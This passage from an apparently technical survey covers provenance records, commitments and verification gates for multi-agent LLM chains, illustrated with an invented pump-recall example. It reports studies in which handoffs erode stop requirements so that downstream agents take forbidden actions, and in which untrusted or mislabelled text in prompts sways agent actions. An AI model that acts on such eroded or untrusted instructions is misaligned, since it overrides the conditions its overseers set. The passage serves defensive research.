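Alshammari and Bahsi set out what each kind of evidence establishes. The table puts their main limits in plainer words.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's signature | Who wrote the message | That anyone logged, delivered or received it |
| Proof of entry in the log | The log contains the message | That the receiver got it or acted correctly |
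| Receiver's signed receipt | The receiver states that it admitted the message for processing | Delivery, or that the receiver carried out the request |
| Witness's signature | The witness endorsed this state of the log | That the log showed everyone the same state at the time |
| Proof of extension | The later log contains the earlier one unchanged | That the log's operator and the witness did not collude |
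| Chain of delegation | Someone authorised the agent to act for them | That the agent completed the work |

None of this evidence shows that the message is true. Kainan and Hershman add that a valid signature does not show that the signer included every relevant fact. A pump record with a false count of "120 of 120 entries" can still have a valid signature, a place in the log and a timestamp.

Valid evidence can also belong to the wrong event. In one test, Alshammari and Bahsi took an insurance claim that depended on a particular medical result and substituted an earlier, genuine result from the same case. Their checking program rejected the substitute because the signed claim contained a reference to the intended result. In the pump chain, the analysis agent's record should contain the hash of the search record the agent relied on, or someone could attach a genuine record of a search for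 a different pump.

The program also rejected all 17 faulty bundles in the main set of tests. Alshammari and Bahsi designed those faults themselves. In their prototype, the same process ran the log and signed as the witness, so the experiment did not test what an independent witness adds.

### Confidential sources

Sometimes the sender cannot show the evidence to everyone who receives the conclusion. Suppose a hospital's agent searches internal incident reports about the pump, and the hospital wants to send the conclusion to a supplier without the reports. The hospital could replace each confidential value with its hash. This protects a long report, because nobody can guess the full text, but it fails for short or predictable values. A six-digit patient number has only a million possibilities, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all and find the match in seconds.

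In Krausz's draft, a receipt can replace the text of a sensitive claim with its plain SHA-256 hash (SHA-256 is a standard hash function). This hides the claim only from readers who can't guess its exact wording, although the draft presents it as a way to confirm a claim without exposing it. For example, a competitor who suspects that a pump maker has checked the claim "Pump P-100 has a faulty seal" can hash that sentence and compare the result with the receipt. The same receipt contains the unencrypted verdict, so a correct guess reveals both the claim and the verdict. Long claims are harder to guess exactly. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend referring to tool outputs by hash. The risk then depends on the tool, since its whole output might be as short as "0 matches".

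A commitment avoids the problem by mixing in a long random number. To commit to a value $v$, the runtime chooses a secret random number $r$ of fixed length and publishes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, v)$$

An outsider would now have to guess $r$ as well as $v$, which is infeasible if $r$ has, say, 256 random bits. The hospital can later give both to an auditor, who recomputes $c$. The hospital cannot substitute a different value, because it would have to find another pair with the same hash. Each field needs its own random number, so that opening one does not help anyone guess the others. The hospital must also keep the random numbers safe, since nobody can check the commitments without them.

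Encryption suits an auditor who needs to read the contents without asking the hospital again. The runtime encrypts the confidential part with the auditor's public key and sends it with the rest, as Zhu and Chang did with the private part of their receipts. The sender has to choose the auditor in advance, and the auditor must still have the key years later. Some model providers, however, encrypt their models' reasoning before anyone else can record it, and Birkholz and colleagues note that auditing that reasoning then depends on the provider's cooperation.

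Redaction removes material after it has been recorded, for example when privacy law requires the hospital to delete a patient's details. Slides for an IETF meeting describe removing one reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of an agent's trace. If a single signature covers the full text, any deletion invalidates the signature. The runtime can instead make a commitment to each entry and sign the list of commitments. The hospital can then delete an entry and its random number but keep the commitment, so the signature remains valid and readers can see that an entry is missing. They can no longer check any claim that depended on the deleted entry.

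A record may reveal information even when its contents are hidden. In Birkholz and colleagues' format, the outer label of a signed record shows the session identifier, the agent's vendor and the times even when the contents are encrypted. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registering a bare hash in a public log still reveals that an interaction took place around that time. They suggest giving each service a different identifier for the same chain, so that services cannot combine their records to follow a user. Completeness fields also reveal information, since the supplier can learn from "80 of 120 reports examined" how many incident reports the hospital holds. The hospital could replace both numbers with commitments, but the supplier's software could not then tell that a third of the reports were unread.

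## Passing the record from one agent to the next

A signature covers the record as the runtime wrote it, but the analysis agent in the invented pump chain writes a new output rather than just forwarding that record. The output has new wording and perhaps a new claim. If it is plain prose, the drafting agent never receives the signed counts, dates and lineage.

### Five agents, with and without a record

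*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) measures how repeated rewriting affects a claim. It uses only those claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, that have too little evidence available to support or contradict them. Each claim passed through five agents, and every agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one. In one condition, the agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other, it received a structured record with the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and the history of earlier handoffs, and had to return all of these as structured data.

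After each stage, a language-inference model checked whether the agent's text implied the original claim and whether the claim implied the text. If both were true, the claim had kept its meaning. If only the text implied the claim, the agent had added something. Other labels covered claims that had lost some of their content, turned into a contradiction or disappeared.

In the mixed chain, a different model handled each stage:

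| Stage and model | Meaning kept, text only | Meaning kept, with record | All record fields intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qwen3 8B | 93.53% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Gemma 3 4B | 90.33% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Llama 3.1 8B | 79.27% | 100% | 99.67% |
| 4. Mistral 7B | 41.60% | 95.80% | 64.60% |
| 5. Granite 3.3 8B | 31.33% | 95.73% | 99.93% |

By the end of the text-only chain, an average of 59% of the statements in an output had no basis in the original claim or the evidence, compared with about 3% with the record. Chains that used the same model at all five stages distorted claims less. Averaged over the five models, 62.67% of claims kept their meaning with text alone and 96.95% with the record.

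A claim that "kept its meaning" was an unsupported claim that reached the end unchanged, so these percentages don't measure truth. The benefit is that the claim could arrive with its "unsupported" label attached.

The experiment probably overstates the effect a record would have in a research chain. No agent received new evidence, so an agent could score perfectly by copying its input, whereas an analysis agent has to add something. The two conditions also differed in their prompts and output formats. A model that has to fill in a claim field may copy the claim because the field is there, whatever the other fields contain. Cao and Dou did not test the fields separately. The models are also small. Their order never changed, so the sharp drop at stage four could be due to Mistral, its position or the text it received.

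Only 64.60% of Mistral's outputs passed the test. To pass, an output had to repeat the support status, source and evidence the agent had received, and give the correct history. At the next stage, 99.93% of Granite's outputs passed, but this does not mean that the chain recovered. The test compared Granite's fields with what Granite had received, so Granite could pass by copying a source that Mistral had altered.

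### Later agents also correct and delete

Rewriting can remove errors too. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. They used reference facts and a judge model to score each output for hallucination (content without factual support) on a scale from 0 to 1. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

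Following individual claims from one agent to the next helps explain how both could fall. The next agent corrected 35.2% of the claims and weakened another 19.4%. In 21.3% of cases an error remained, and in 7.3% it got worse. But agents deleted 11.4% of the claims, and spoiled or needlessly removed a further 3.8% that had been accurate. Part of the improvement therefore came from saying less. Someone who reads only the final text cannot tell whether an agent refuted a missing claim or just left it out.

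The last model also mattered. Chains that ended with LLaMA had lower final hallucination scores (0.263 and 0.271) than chains that ended with GPT-5.3 (0.326 and 0.338), but they were slightly less accurate.

Every agent in these chains saw the original question and all the earlier outputs, so the chains were not pure relays. The models also already knew the topics. An agent can correct a mistake about photosynthesis from memory, but not a mistake about how many register entries another agent left unread. Even on these familiar topics, a single agent with retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain, at 0.815.

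### Many pages, one origin

Lineage is especially easy to lose at a handoff, because an agent can truthfully write in its summary that "three pages agree" without mentioning that all three copied one notice. In the LaunderBench experiments, seven of twelve models often mistook such copies for confirmation. To check whether the five careful models were merely refusing everything, Jiao and colleagues wrote matched controls for 96 of the 100 scenarios. In each control, at least two independent primary records support the same claim.

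The weak origins often sounded weak because some of their writers admitted to guessing, so a model could have reacted to the tone and ignored the citations. To separate these effects, Jiao and colleagues built 100 pairs in which every page has the same neutral style and only two citation links differ. All the links lead back to a single registry entry in one version and to two independent entries in the other. The table shows how often each model presented the claim as established.

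| Model | Weak origin | Sound control | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
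| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers decisively when the links changed. Haiku and Sonnet had looked just as careful in the main test, but they accepted most of the one-origin claims once the pages no longer sounded doubtful. Jiao and colleagues then rewrote the origin pages as admitted guesses. Every model responded to the admission, and none accepted more than 4% of the claims in either version.

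A summary can easily drop that caveat. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini accepted no claims when every page repeated the caveat and 2 when only the original page had it. It accepted 23 when the original page was missing and the remaining pages repeated the claim confidently, without the caveat. Something similar happened with real errors that had spread through Wikipedia. One began with an edit flagged "citation needed", and the pages that repeated the claim left out the flag.

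Jiao and colleagues also gave the neutral pages to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model outside the main group of twelve. It accepted 18 of the 100 one-origin claims and 99 of the two-origin claims. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested four models newer than any of these. They gave each model six reports from two sources and stated exactly how reliable the reports were and how far reports from one source shared their errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly as probability theory requires. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement within a source, and GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight overall. The prompt supplied the lineage, so the results do not show whether the better models would have discovered it. They suggest that a chain using cheaper models for routine steps still has the double-counting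 problem seen in older models.

### How far lineage can be recovered

Copying is common in ordinary publishing. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The sample probably left out many matching articles, so the true share is likely higher. In 150 linked pairs, most copying came from news agencies, outlets with the same owner, or syndication.

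Copies of the same report can sway a model that judges claims. Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people, first in one report and then in three identical reprints from different outlets. The acceptance rate rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models.

Software can find only some of this copying. Text matching linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of 200 articles reworded by a language model. A test that checks for new names, figures and quotations detected 91% of the rewrites by phi4. It detected only 17% of real articles that shared a source, apparently because journalists usually add details.

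An empty lineage field therefore does not show that a source is independent. The field needs a separate value for "no copying found", along with the method used to check for copying. LaunderBench does not test this problem because its pages always show their citations.

### Passing the verdict

If many models cannot use lineage reliably, one solution is to send them the conclusion it supports. Jiao and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 30 weak-origin scenarios with increasing levels of help. The model presented 22 claims as established when given the complete citation graph, 6 when given a list of the origins, and 4 when given its own written diagnosis. It presented none as established when given a verdict on the sources, such as "single unverified origin".

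More structure can even reduce accuracy. In another test, GPT-4o had to say whether each person in a chain of reports had heard the news from a witness or secondhand. It made no mistakes when it read the chain in ordinary sentences, but when it received an explicit list of who told whom, its accuracy fell to 25% for people six steps from the witness.

In the handoff experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 read the pages once and wrote a short briefing and a record. The record gave the value, the type of sourcing, whether independent sources had verified the value, and the basis for that judgement. Four OpenAI models then answered from the briefing and the record, without the pages. Together, they presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 sound ones. Replacing the structured record with a fixed English sentence containing the same information made no difference.

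Asking Opus to explain the sourcing in its own prose worked less well. The answering models still rejected every weak claim, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 sound ones, because the prose sometimes added doubts that went beyond the verdict. Accuracy depended on no model rewording the verdict on the way.

Requirements for action weaken in handoffs in much the same way. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines workflows in which a reviewer correctly identifies an unmet condition, such as a missing security approval. In one example, the handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. Repeated compression weakened or removed the requirement in 97.2% of cases.

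Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged handoffs and ran each through two executing agents. The repair restored a stop label, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. The agents' recognition of the requirement rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Recognition reached only 40.6% when the repair left out the stop label, but stayed above 90% when it left out any one of the other fields. The tasks were synthetic, but the result agrees with LaunderBench's finding that a downstream agent responds much more reliably to a stated conclusion than to facts from which it could have drawn that conclusion.

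### A wrong verdict travels too

Jiao and colleagues repeated the handoff with a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, assigning the verdicts. It mislabelled 41 of the 100 weak scenarios as resting on independent sources. The four answering models then presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong verdict, and in none of the 236 with a correct one. Without the pages, they could do little but follow the verdict, so the chain was as reliable as the agent that assigned it.

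Developers can test that agent separately, provided they use both weak and sound cases. Nine of 20 models labelled every case correctly, including inexpensive ones such as GPT-5-mini. Mistral 7B called almost everything weak, so it labelled all 100 weak cases correctly but only 1 of the 96 sound ones. In a chain, it would have blocked nearly every well-supported claim.

A correct label can also cause an overreaction. When Metales and colleagues added a note that three reports were reprints of one story, phi4 and Llama 3.2 largely ignored it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, even the true ones. Given a single report without a note, Gemini had accepted 64% of the false claims. Three copies of a report provide no less evidence than one, so the model seems to have treated the note as a warning about the content. The record should state the number of origins separately from any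 judgement of their quality.

For these reasons, each agent should pass on the verdict together with the evidence behind it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a structured field can hide doubt about whether its own value is correct, just as a retrieved passage can hide doubt about how much the search covered. If the pump record contained only "well supported", the drafting agent could not question it. If the record also included the origins and counts, even a simple program could detect that the label "independent sources" conflicts with a lineage field that lists one dealer's notice.

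### Copying fields and adding a step

Software should copy the inherited fields, because copying requires no judgement and Mistral's failures show what can happen when a model has to retype them. The model can still read the fields, but the runtime should attach the originals to the model's output.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested a related way to pass on a user's requirements. A model extracted each requirement with a quotation from the request. Code discarded any item whose quotation did not appear word for word in the request, signed the list, and checked the final decision against it where two branches merged. When someone altered the list in transit, unsigned lists led to many violations and signed lists led to none. Signing could not correct a requirement that the model had extracted wrongly. In the main experiment, replacing the extracted list with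 a perfect one eliminated all the remaining unsafe decisions.

These checks can also stop good work. With gpt-oss-20b, one of the other models, the share of requests completed correctly was 28.7 percentage points lower than with an ordinary structured handoff.

Each claim needs an identifier that stays the same until its wording changes. When an agent rewords a claim, the software should issue a new identifier, link it to the old one, and record how the two versions are related. Cao and Dou's categories could serve as a starting list: same meaning, expanded, contracted, contradicted or lost. The record should keep an entry for each deleted claim, with the reason for its deletion. An auditor could then distinguish the corrections in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains from the accidental losses.

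The agent then adds an entry for its own step, containing its inference and any new sources or assumptions. It should also record how each source bears on the claim because, as Wang and colleagues note, current systems often fail to distinguish between a citation being present, being relevant and supporting the claim. They consider tracing claims that agents have transformed along the way an unsolved problem, so a model's account of its own step remains a self-report until something checks it.

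If the analysis agent in the pump example noticed the gaps, it could send this record (all details invented):

```yaml
claim:
  id: recall-2
  text: Entries 1-80 of the 5 September register name no recall for P-100.
  derived_from: recall-1
  relation: contracted
inherited:
  record: sha256:5be2...
  edition: 2026-09-05
  examined: entries 1-80 of 120
  web_origins: 1 (dealer's notice)
  copied_by: runtime
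verdict:
  recall-1: not supported
  recall-2: supported
  reason: 40 entries unread; edition three months old
  checker: support-check 2.0
step_added:
  inference: narrowed the claim to the entries read
  new_sources: none
  origin: self-reported
```

The original claim, `recall-1`, is still in the record with its verdict. If the drafting agent writes "There is no open safety recall" after all, a program can match the sentence to a claim that the record already marks as unsupported.

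### Merging records when branches join

Suppose the operator adds a second search agent that works in parallel. It reads pages 4 to 6 of the same register edition, which hold entries 61 to 120, and finds no match. It also finds one web page, a copy of the dealer's notice. The analysis agent now receives two records.

Adding the counts would give 140 entries out of 120. The error is obvious here, but it would go unnoticed if the overlap were smaller or the register larger. The software has to combine the lists of entries, which together cover all 120. Similarly, each branch can truthfully report one web origin, and an agent that receives only those two verdicts may conclude that there are two origins. The merged record can avoid this mistake only if both branches also identify the origin. The software therefore has to work out a new verdict from the merged evidence, because it cannot add up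 the branches' verdicts or put them to a vote.

| Field | Rule for merging | Result for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Join only those with the same identifier; link the others | Two claims about different entries stay separate |
| Sources | Join copies with the same content hash | One register edition |
| Lineage | Group sources by origin; leave unknown origins as "unknown" | Four web pages, one known origin |
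| Completeness | Combine lists of items within one edition; never add totals | 120 of 120 entries |
| Date | Use the oldest edition on which the claim depends | 5 September |
| Origin labels | Give a combined value the weakest label among its inputs | One self-reported input makes the result self-reported |
| Contrary evidence | Keep every entry, with its branch | None found in either branch |
| Verdict | Work it out again from the merged fields | That edition lists no open recall |

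If the second agent had used a December edition, the lists could not be combined, because the register might have added or renumbered entries in the meantime. The merged record would have to keep the two counts separate.

Removing verbatim copies from a group of sources with the same origin is usually safe. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed four judge models only the earliest report from each chain of copies. The models' acceptance of copied lies fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while their acceptance of truths fell by at most 4.2 points. But two journalists who interview the same official may each catch something that the other missed. Shao and colleagues found that telling Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once made their answers worse when reports with a common source had independent errors. The merged record should therefore keep all such reports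 in one group, with whatever the checker knows about how closely they depend on each other.

A label may also be too coarse for the merged evidence. The label in the LaunderBench handoff had no option for a claim with one real source and several echoes, so Jiao and colleagues added the number of independent sources to the record they released. Having software count these sources from the lineage links is safer than asking a small model. Jiao and colleagues asked 13 models to count the real sources behind a claim, and all of them usually found the single real source among the echoes. When a claim had no real source, GPT-4o-mini answered "zero" in only 3 of 30 cases.

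### Keeping the record small

A record that contains every earlier record grows with each handoff. If ten agents in sequence each add 3 KB (an invented figure), the last output carries 30 KB of metadata, and branches that share an ancestor may each include a copy of its record. A long record also takes up space in the downstream model's context. The runtime can avoid most of this by sending the current claims with their verdicts, origins, dates and gaps, plus the hash and location of each earlier record.

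A short record can save money when several agents rely on the same sources. In Jiao and colleagues' handoff test, the briefing and record were about a third the size of the original pages. At July 2026 prices, using Opus to read and label the sources for 1,000 questions cost $11.30, and using the cheaper models to write the answers then cost about $0.09 per 1,000. Using Opus to answer 1,000 questions directly cost $12.80, so the handoff saved little when each record was used once but was more than ten times cheaper when each was used for ten answers. A developer who needs only one answer might do better to use a cheap model that already handles sources carefully, such as GPT-5-mini.

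When a record has to shrink further, the software should remove the echoes first and the origin last. In the caveat pilot, keeping the confident copies and removing the page with the doubt raised the number of claims GPT-4o-mini accepted from 2 to 23. The software should also keep known gaps, because a later agent cannot reconstruct them from the remaining sources. It should record how many items it removed and where the full copy is, as it would for a shortened tool result.

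## How a downstream agent checks a conclusion

In the invented pump chain, suppose the analysis agent passes on the original sentence, "There is no open safety recall for pump P-100", with the full record attached. The drafting agent could read the record and judge for itself, but models often handle such information badly. Software can instead do most of the checking at the gate, where the downstream system accepts, qualifies, rechecks or refuses a conclusion.

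### The procedure

The brackets show whether an ordinary program can carry out a step or the step needs a model's judgement. All the pump details are invented.

1. Validate the format and signature (mechanical). A program checks that the record has every field this type of claim requires and that the signature matches the operator's public key. The pump record passes. This identifies the signer and rules out later changes, but the contents could still be false.
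2. Fetch each source and match its hash (mechanical). The program recomputes the hashes of the stored register copy and the three web pages, and all of them match. The live register would give a different hash simply because it has changed since September, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.
3. Test whether each passage supports the claim (model, except for exact values). A program can search the 80 entries for "P-100" and find nothing. Only a model could judge whether an entry about "all P-series pumps made in 2024" covers this pump, but none of the 80 raises such a question. Each web page, taken at face value, supports the claim.
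4. Count independent origins (mechanical if the record contains the lineage, otherwise a model has to look for copying). The program follows the links from all three web pages to one dealer's notice.
5. Test whether the versions are current (mechanical if the source publishes edition dates). The register now has an edition dated 4 December, so the copy from 5 September is out of date.
6. Compare completeness with what the claim type needs (mechanical if the total is known). A claim that no recall exists needs every entry, and the search agent read 80 of 120.
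7. Accept, qualify, recheck or refuse (mechanical, by a rule set in advance). The record fails steps 5 and 6, and more work could repair both failures. The program therefore sends the search agent back to read the whole December edition. Reading only pages 5 and 6 would not be enough, because the register may have renumbered its entries.

The same sentence about the pump could lead to any of the four decisions, depending on the record:

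| Decision | When it applies | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Every required test passes | The agent read all of the 4 December edition and found no recall |
| Qualify | The evidence supports a narrower claim that is still useful | "The first 80 of 120 entries in the 5 September edition name no recall for P-100" |
| Recheck | More work could close the gap | Fetch the December edition and read every entry |
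| Refuse | The evidence contradicts the claim, or nobody can close the gap and the narrower claim is useless | An entry lists an open recall for P-100 |

*SCAFFOLD* (Cho and Gupta, 2026) proposes a similar rule for deciding whether an agent may reuse a procedure that has passed its tests. The rule forbids reuse if a prohibition applies, allows it if every requirement is met and nothing important is unresolved, and otherwise requires a test or a review. An unresolved question never counts as support. Evidence that is too old to support a claim can still count against it. For example, if the September edition had listed an open recall for the pump, the gate should not discard that entry just because the edition is out of date.

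### What a program can check and what needs a model

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker called Sauron that divides the work in much the same way. It checks whether an agent's run met a list of criteria, using the log of the run and the files and data the agent left behind. A model investigates and proposes claims, each with a type and the location of its source. Software then tries to fetch the source and rejects the claim if the fetch fails. A program checks exact claims, for example whether the agent called a particular tool, which of two events came first, or whether a stored value equals $20,000. Other claims go to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the first model's reasoning cannot influence it. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it.

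An example from Sanayei and colleagues shows why a checker needs the log. A user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report. The saved report gives a total of $1,147 for Amazon, but the account data the agent retrieved gives $1,832.48. The error isn't visible from the report alone. Sauron's F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms into one figure with a maximum of 1, fell by 0.15 when its access to the log was removed.

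Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron scored 0.96 on 2,586 human-labelled criteria, compared with 0.92 for the strongest rival. Each criterion cost about 12 cents to check. In another test on 637 pairs of runs, each with a fault planted in one run, Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs.

Most of the benefit of verifying claims came from the isolated model call, and removing it lowered the score by 0.03. Sending the exact claims to the model as well made no difference, partly because exact claims were rare. Mechanical checks are therefore useful more for their repeatability than for their accuracy. A program returns the same answer every time, and persuasive text in a source cannot change that answer.

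Two of Sauron's rules apply directly to "no open recall". Under its rule on absence, a search that returns no matches is not evidence about material that nobody examined. For criteria with words such as "all" or "none", Sauron also checks whether the verified claims cover the whole set, using a further model call when judging eight or more criteria together. In the pump example, a checker could correctly verify 80 separate claims that an entry does not name P-100, but those claims would cover only two thirds of the register.

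Sauron disagreed with the human labels on 65 criteria. All but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed, and Sauron usually applied the stricter reading. A pump checker could similarly disagree with a human about whether "open safety recall" includes a maker's voluntary offer to replace a seal.

The labelled and planted-fault tests used recorded runs of a single agent, Opus 4.8, on personal-assistant tasks. The researchers planted the faults themselves and did not test Sauron against agents trained to fool it.

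### Checker errors

Testing whether a passage supports a claim is harder than testing whether the link works. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) added errors and misleading citations to a long report, then extracted 624 pairs of a claim and its source. The links worked in 98.4% of the pairs, but the source supported the claim in only 18.4%. In one example, the report called a Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook page that defines Taylor series as infinite sums.

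Leung and colleagues found that eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on factual support, using an F1 score based on correctly accepted citations. The differences were too small to be statistically reliable, even though the most expensive model cost about 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. Among models with similar scores, some accepted too many bad citations and others rejected too many good ones. These scores are not comparable with Sauron's because the tasks and the scoring differ.

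Legal citations are especially difficult to check. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns about citations that name a real case and the right page but do not support the claim. A checker can mistake such a page for support because it discusses the same subject. The paper suggests having the checker first locate the relevant content, then judge separately whether it supports the claim.

The consequences of checker error depend on how many bad claims there are to find. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. The checker catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

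| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Supported claims | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All claims | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The check reduces the share of unsupported claims from 10% of those that arrive to about 1.2% of those that pass, but a third of the flags are false. If the upstream agents improved and only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would raise about 59 flags, of which about 50 would be false.

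False flags also become more likely as a report includes more claims. If a checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each supported claim, a report with 20 supported claims has a 64% chance of at least one false flag. A gate that refused every flagged report would block most sound reports of this size. A flag should normally lead to a recheck of that claim, and the gate should refuse the report only if the recheck confirms the problem.

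Real false-alarm rates can be much higher than 5%. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested 13 tools that look for fabricated or inconsistent entries in reference lists and found false-alarm rates from 4.3% to 70.2%. In the example above, the highest rate would produce about 630 false flags. *HALLMARK* tests only the bibliographic details, not whether the source supports a claim.

### The arithmetic of corroboration

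Agreement between sources should raise confidence only to the extent that the sources could have disagreed. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so its odds are 1 to 1. A source multiplies those odds by 4 if it is four times as likely to report the claim when it is true as when it is false. Two independent sources then give

$$1 \times 4 \times 4 = 16, \qquad \frac{16}{17} \approx 94\%$$

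If one source copied the other, only one factor of 4 applies:

$$1 \times 4 = 4, \qquad \frac{4}{5} = 80\%$$

The copy adds no evidence, because it would have repeated the original whether or not the original was right. If the dealer's notice about the pump were equally strong evidence, an agent that counted three copies of the notice as independent would reach 98% confidence instead of 80%.

Many sources, such as two reporters who interview the same official, fall between these extremes. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, Shao and colleagues give a standard formula for how many independent sources $k$ dependent ones are worth, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors:

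$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, two sources are worth 1.33 independent ones. If they agree exactly, the odds rise to about 6.3 to 1, a probability of 86%. In an experiment with yes-or-no reports, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.7 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6. A gate that counts each source only once, however many reports it gives, is therefore cautious and discards some evidence unless the reports are exact copies.

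*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a rule that a program can use to find the origins. An item $r$ with no parents is its own root, and any other item has all the roots of its parents:

$$\text{Roots}(r) = \begin{cases} \{r\} & \text{if } r \text{ has no parents} \\ \bigcup_{p \,\in\, \text{parents}(r)} \text{Roots}(p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A claim copied through five summaries still has one root. A downstream agent can count roots correctly only if the parent links are complete, because a copy with a missing link looks like a new root. Even separate roots may share an error.

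Software should do this count even when the model can recognise the shared origin. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a report on STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. They asked it which of two other papers came from an independent study, a later analysis of STRIVE or a report on a separate trial, ARISE. GPT-5.5 correctly chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when a separate request asked it to combine the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. It made the same error on two other medical topics.

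On two further topics, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. The instruction had mixed effects on the four smaller models, and five topics is a small sample. Still, Krishna and colleagues show that recognising a shared origin and using that knowledge are different abilities.

Outlet names can also mislead a model. In the experiments by Metales and colleagues, Llama 3.2 accepted false claims backed by three identical reports from different outlets, but accepted none when all three reports came from one outlet. It was apparently responding to the number of names. Passing on only one report from each detected chain of copies, which had helped in their simulated news stream, also helped when they inserted claims into 15,084 real articles. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from between 57% and 67% to 9% for straight copies,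 and to 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points.

### Why the gate should be outside the model

A developer could skip the gate, label each source "trusted" or "untrusted", and let the model decide how to use them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether such labels work, using 450 tasks that each had one correct action. In a typical task, a user asks an agent to email a contract to Alice, and the prompt contains a trusted directory entry, an old memory and an untrusted note that names other recipients.

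The researchers added one sentence to each prompt and changed only its source label. Some sentences supported the correct action and others competed with it, such as "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items." Changing the label altered the chosen action or one of its details in 5.4% of the cases with a competing sentence and 1.7% of those with a supporting one. The models therefore respond to source labels, usually in the right direction. When a competing sentence went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of the answers changed from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

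A competing sentence still caused errors when it was marked "untrusted". The models made errors in 6.7% of cases with no added sentence, 9.5% with one marked "untrusted", and 12.2% with one marked "trusted". These prompts included a written policy on which sources could decide the action. Without the policy, the error rate with the untrusted sentence was 14.9%.

An agent can also have this vulnerability even when it answers correctly. In one task, the user authorises two bags for a flight, but an old stored preference is for four. A small Qwen model answered "two" when given both, but "four" without the user's current authorisation. An agent might therefore behave well until a trusted source fails to load.

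Liao and colleagues deliberately filled their tasks with misleading text, so the rates do not show how often this happens in practice. They tested mainly open-weight models and none of the most capable models available today. The labels were also only words in the prompt, which an attacker could write too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weighted evidence differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing authenticated the claim.

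Software outside the downstream model should therefore accept or reject material before the model reads it. Rejected pages should be withheld entirely, because a page marked "untrusted" can still influence a model that reads it. A model can judge whether a passage supports a claim in an isolated call that returns a verdict, but the software should decide what happens next.

### MATRIX

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tests a gate of this kind called MATRIX. The model interprets documents and proposes actions. MATRIX keeps a permanent log of the policies and facts behind each decision, the evidence that would prove each task complete, and the dependencies between them. It then determines whether a proposal may proceed. Most of the tests used Phi-4, a small model, on office tasks that Salas invented.

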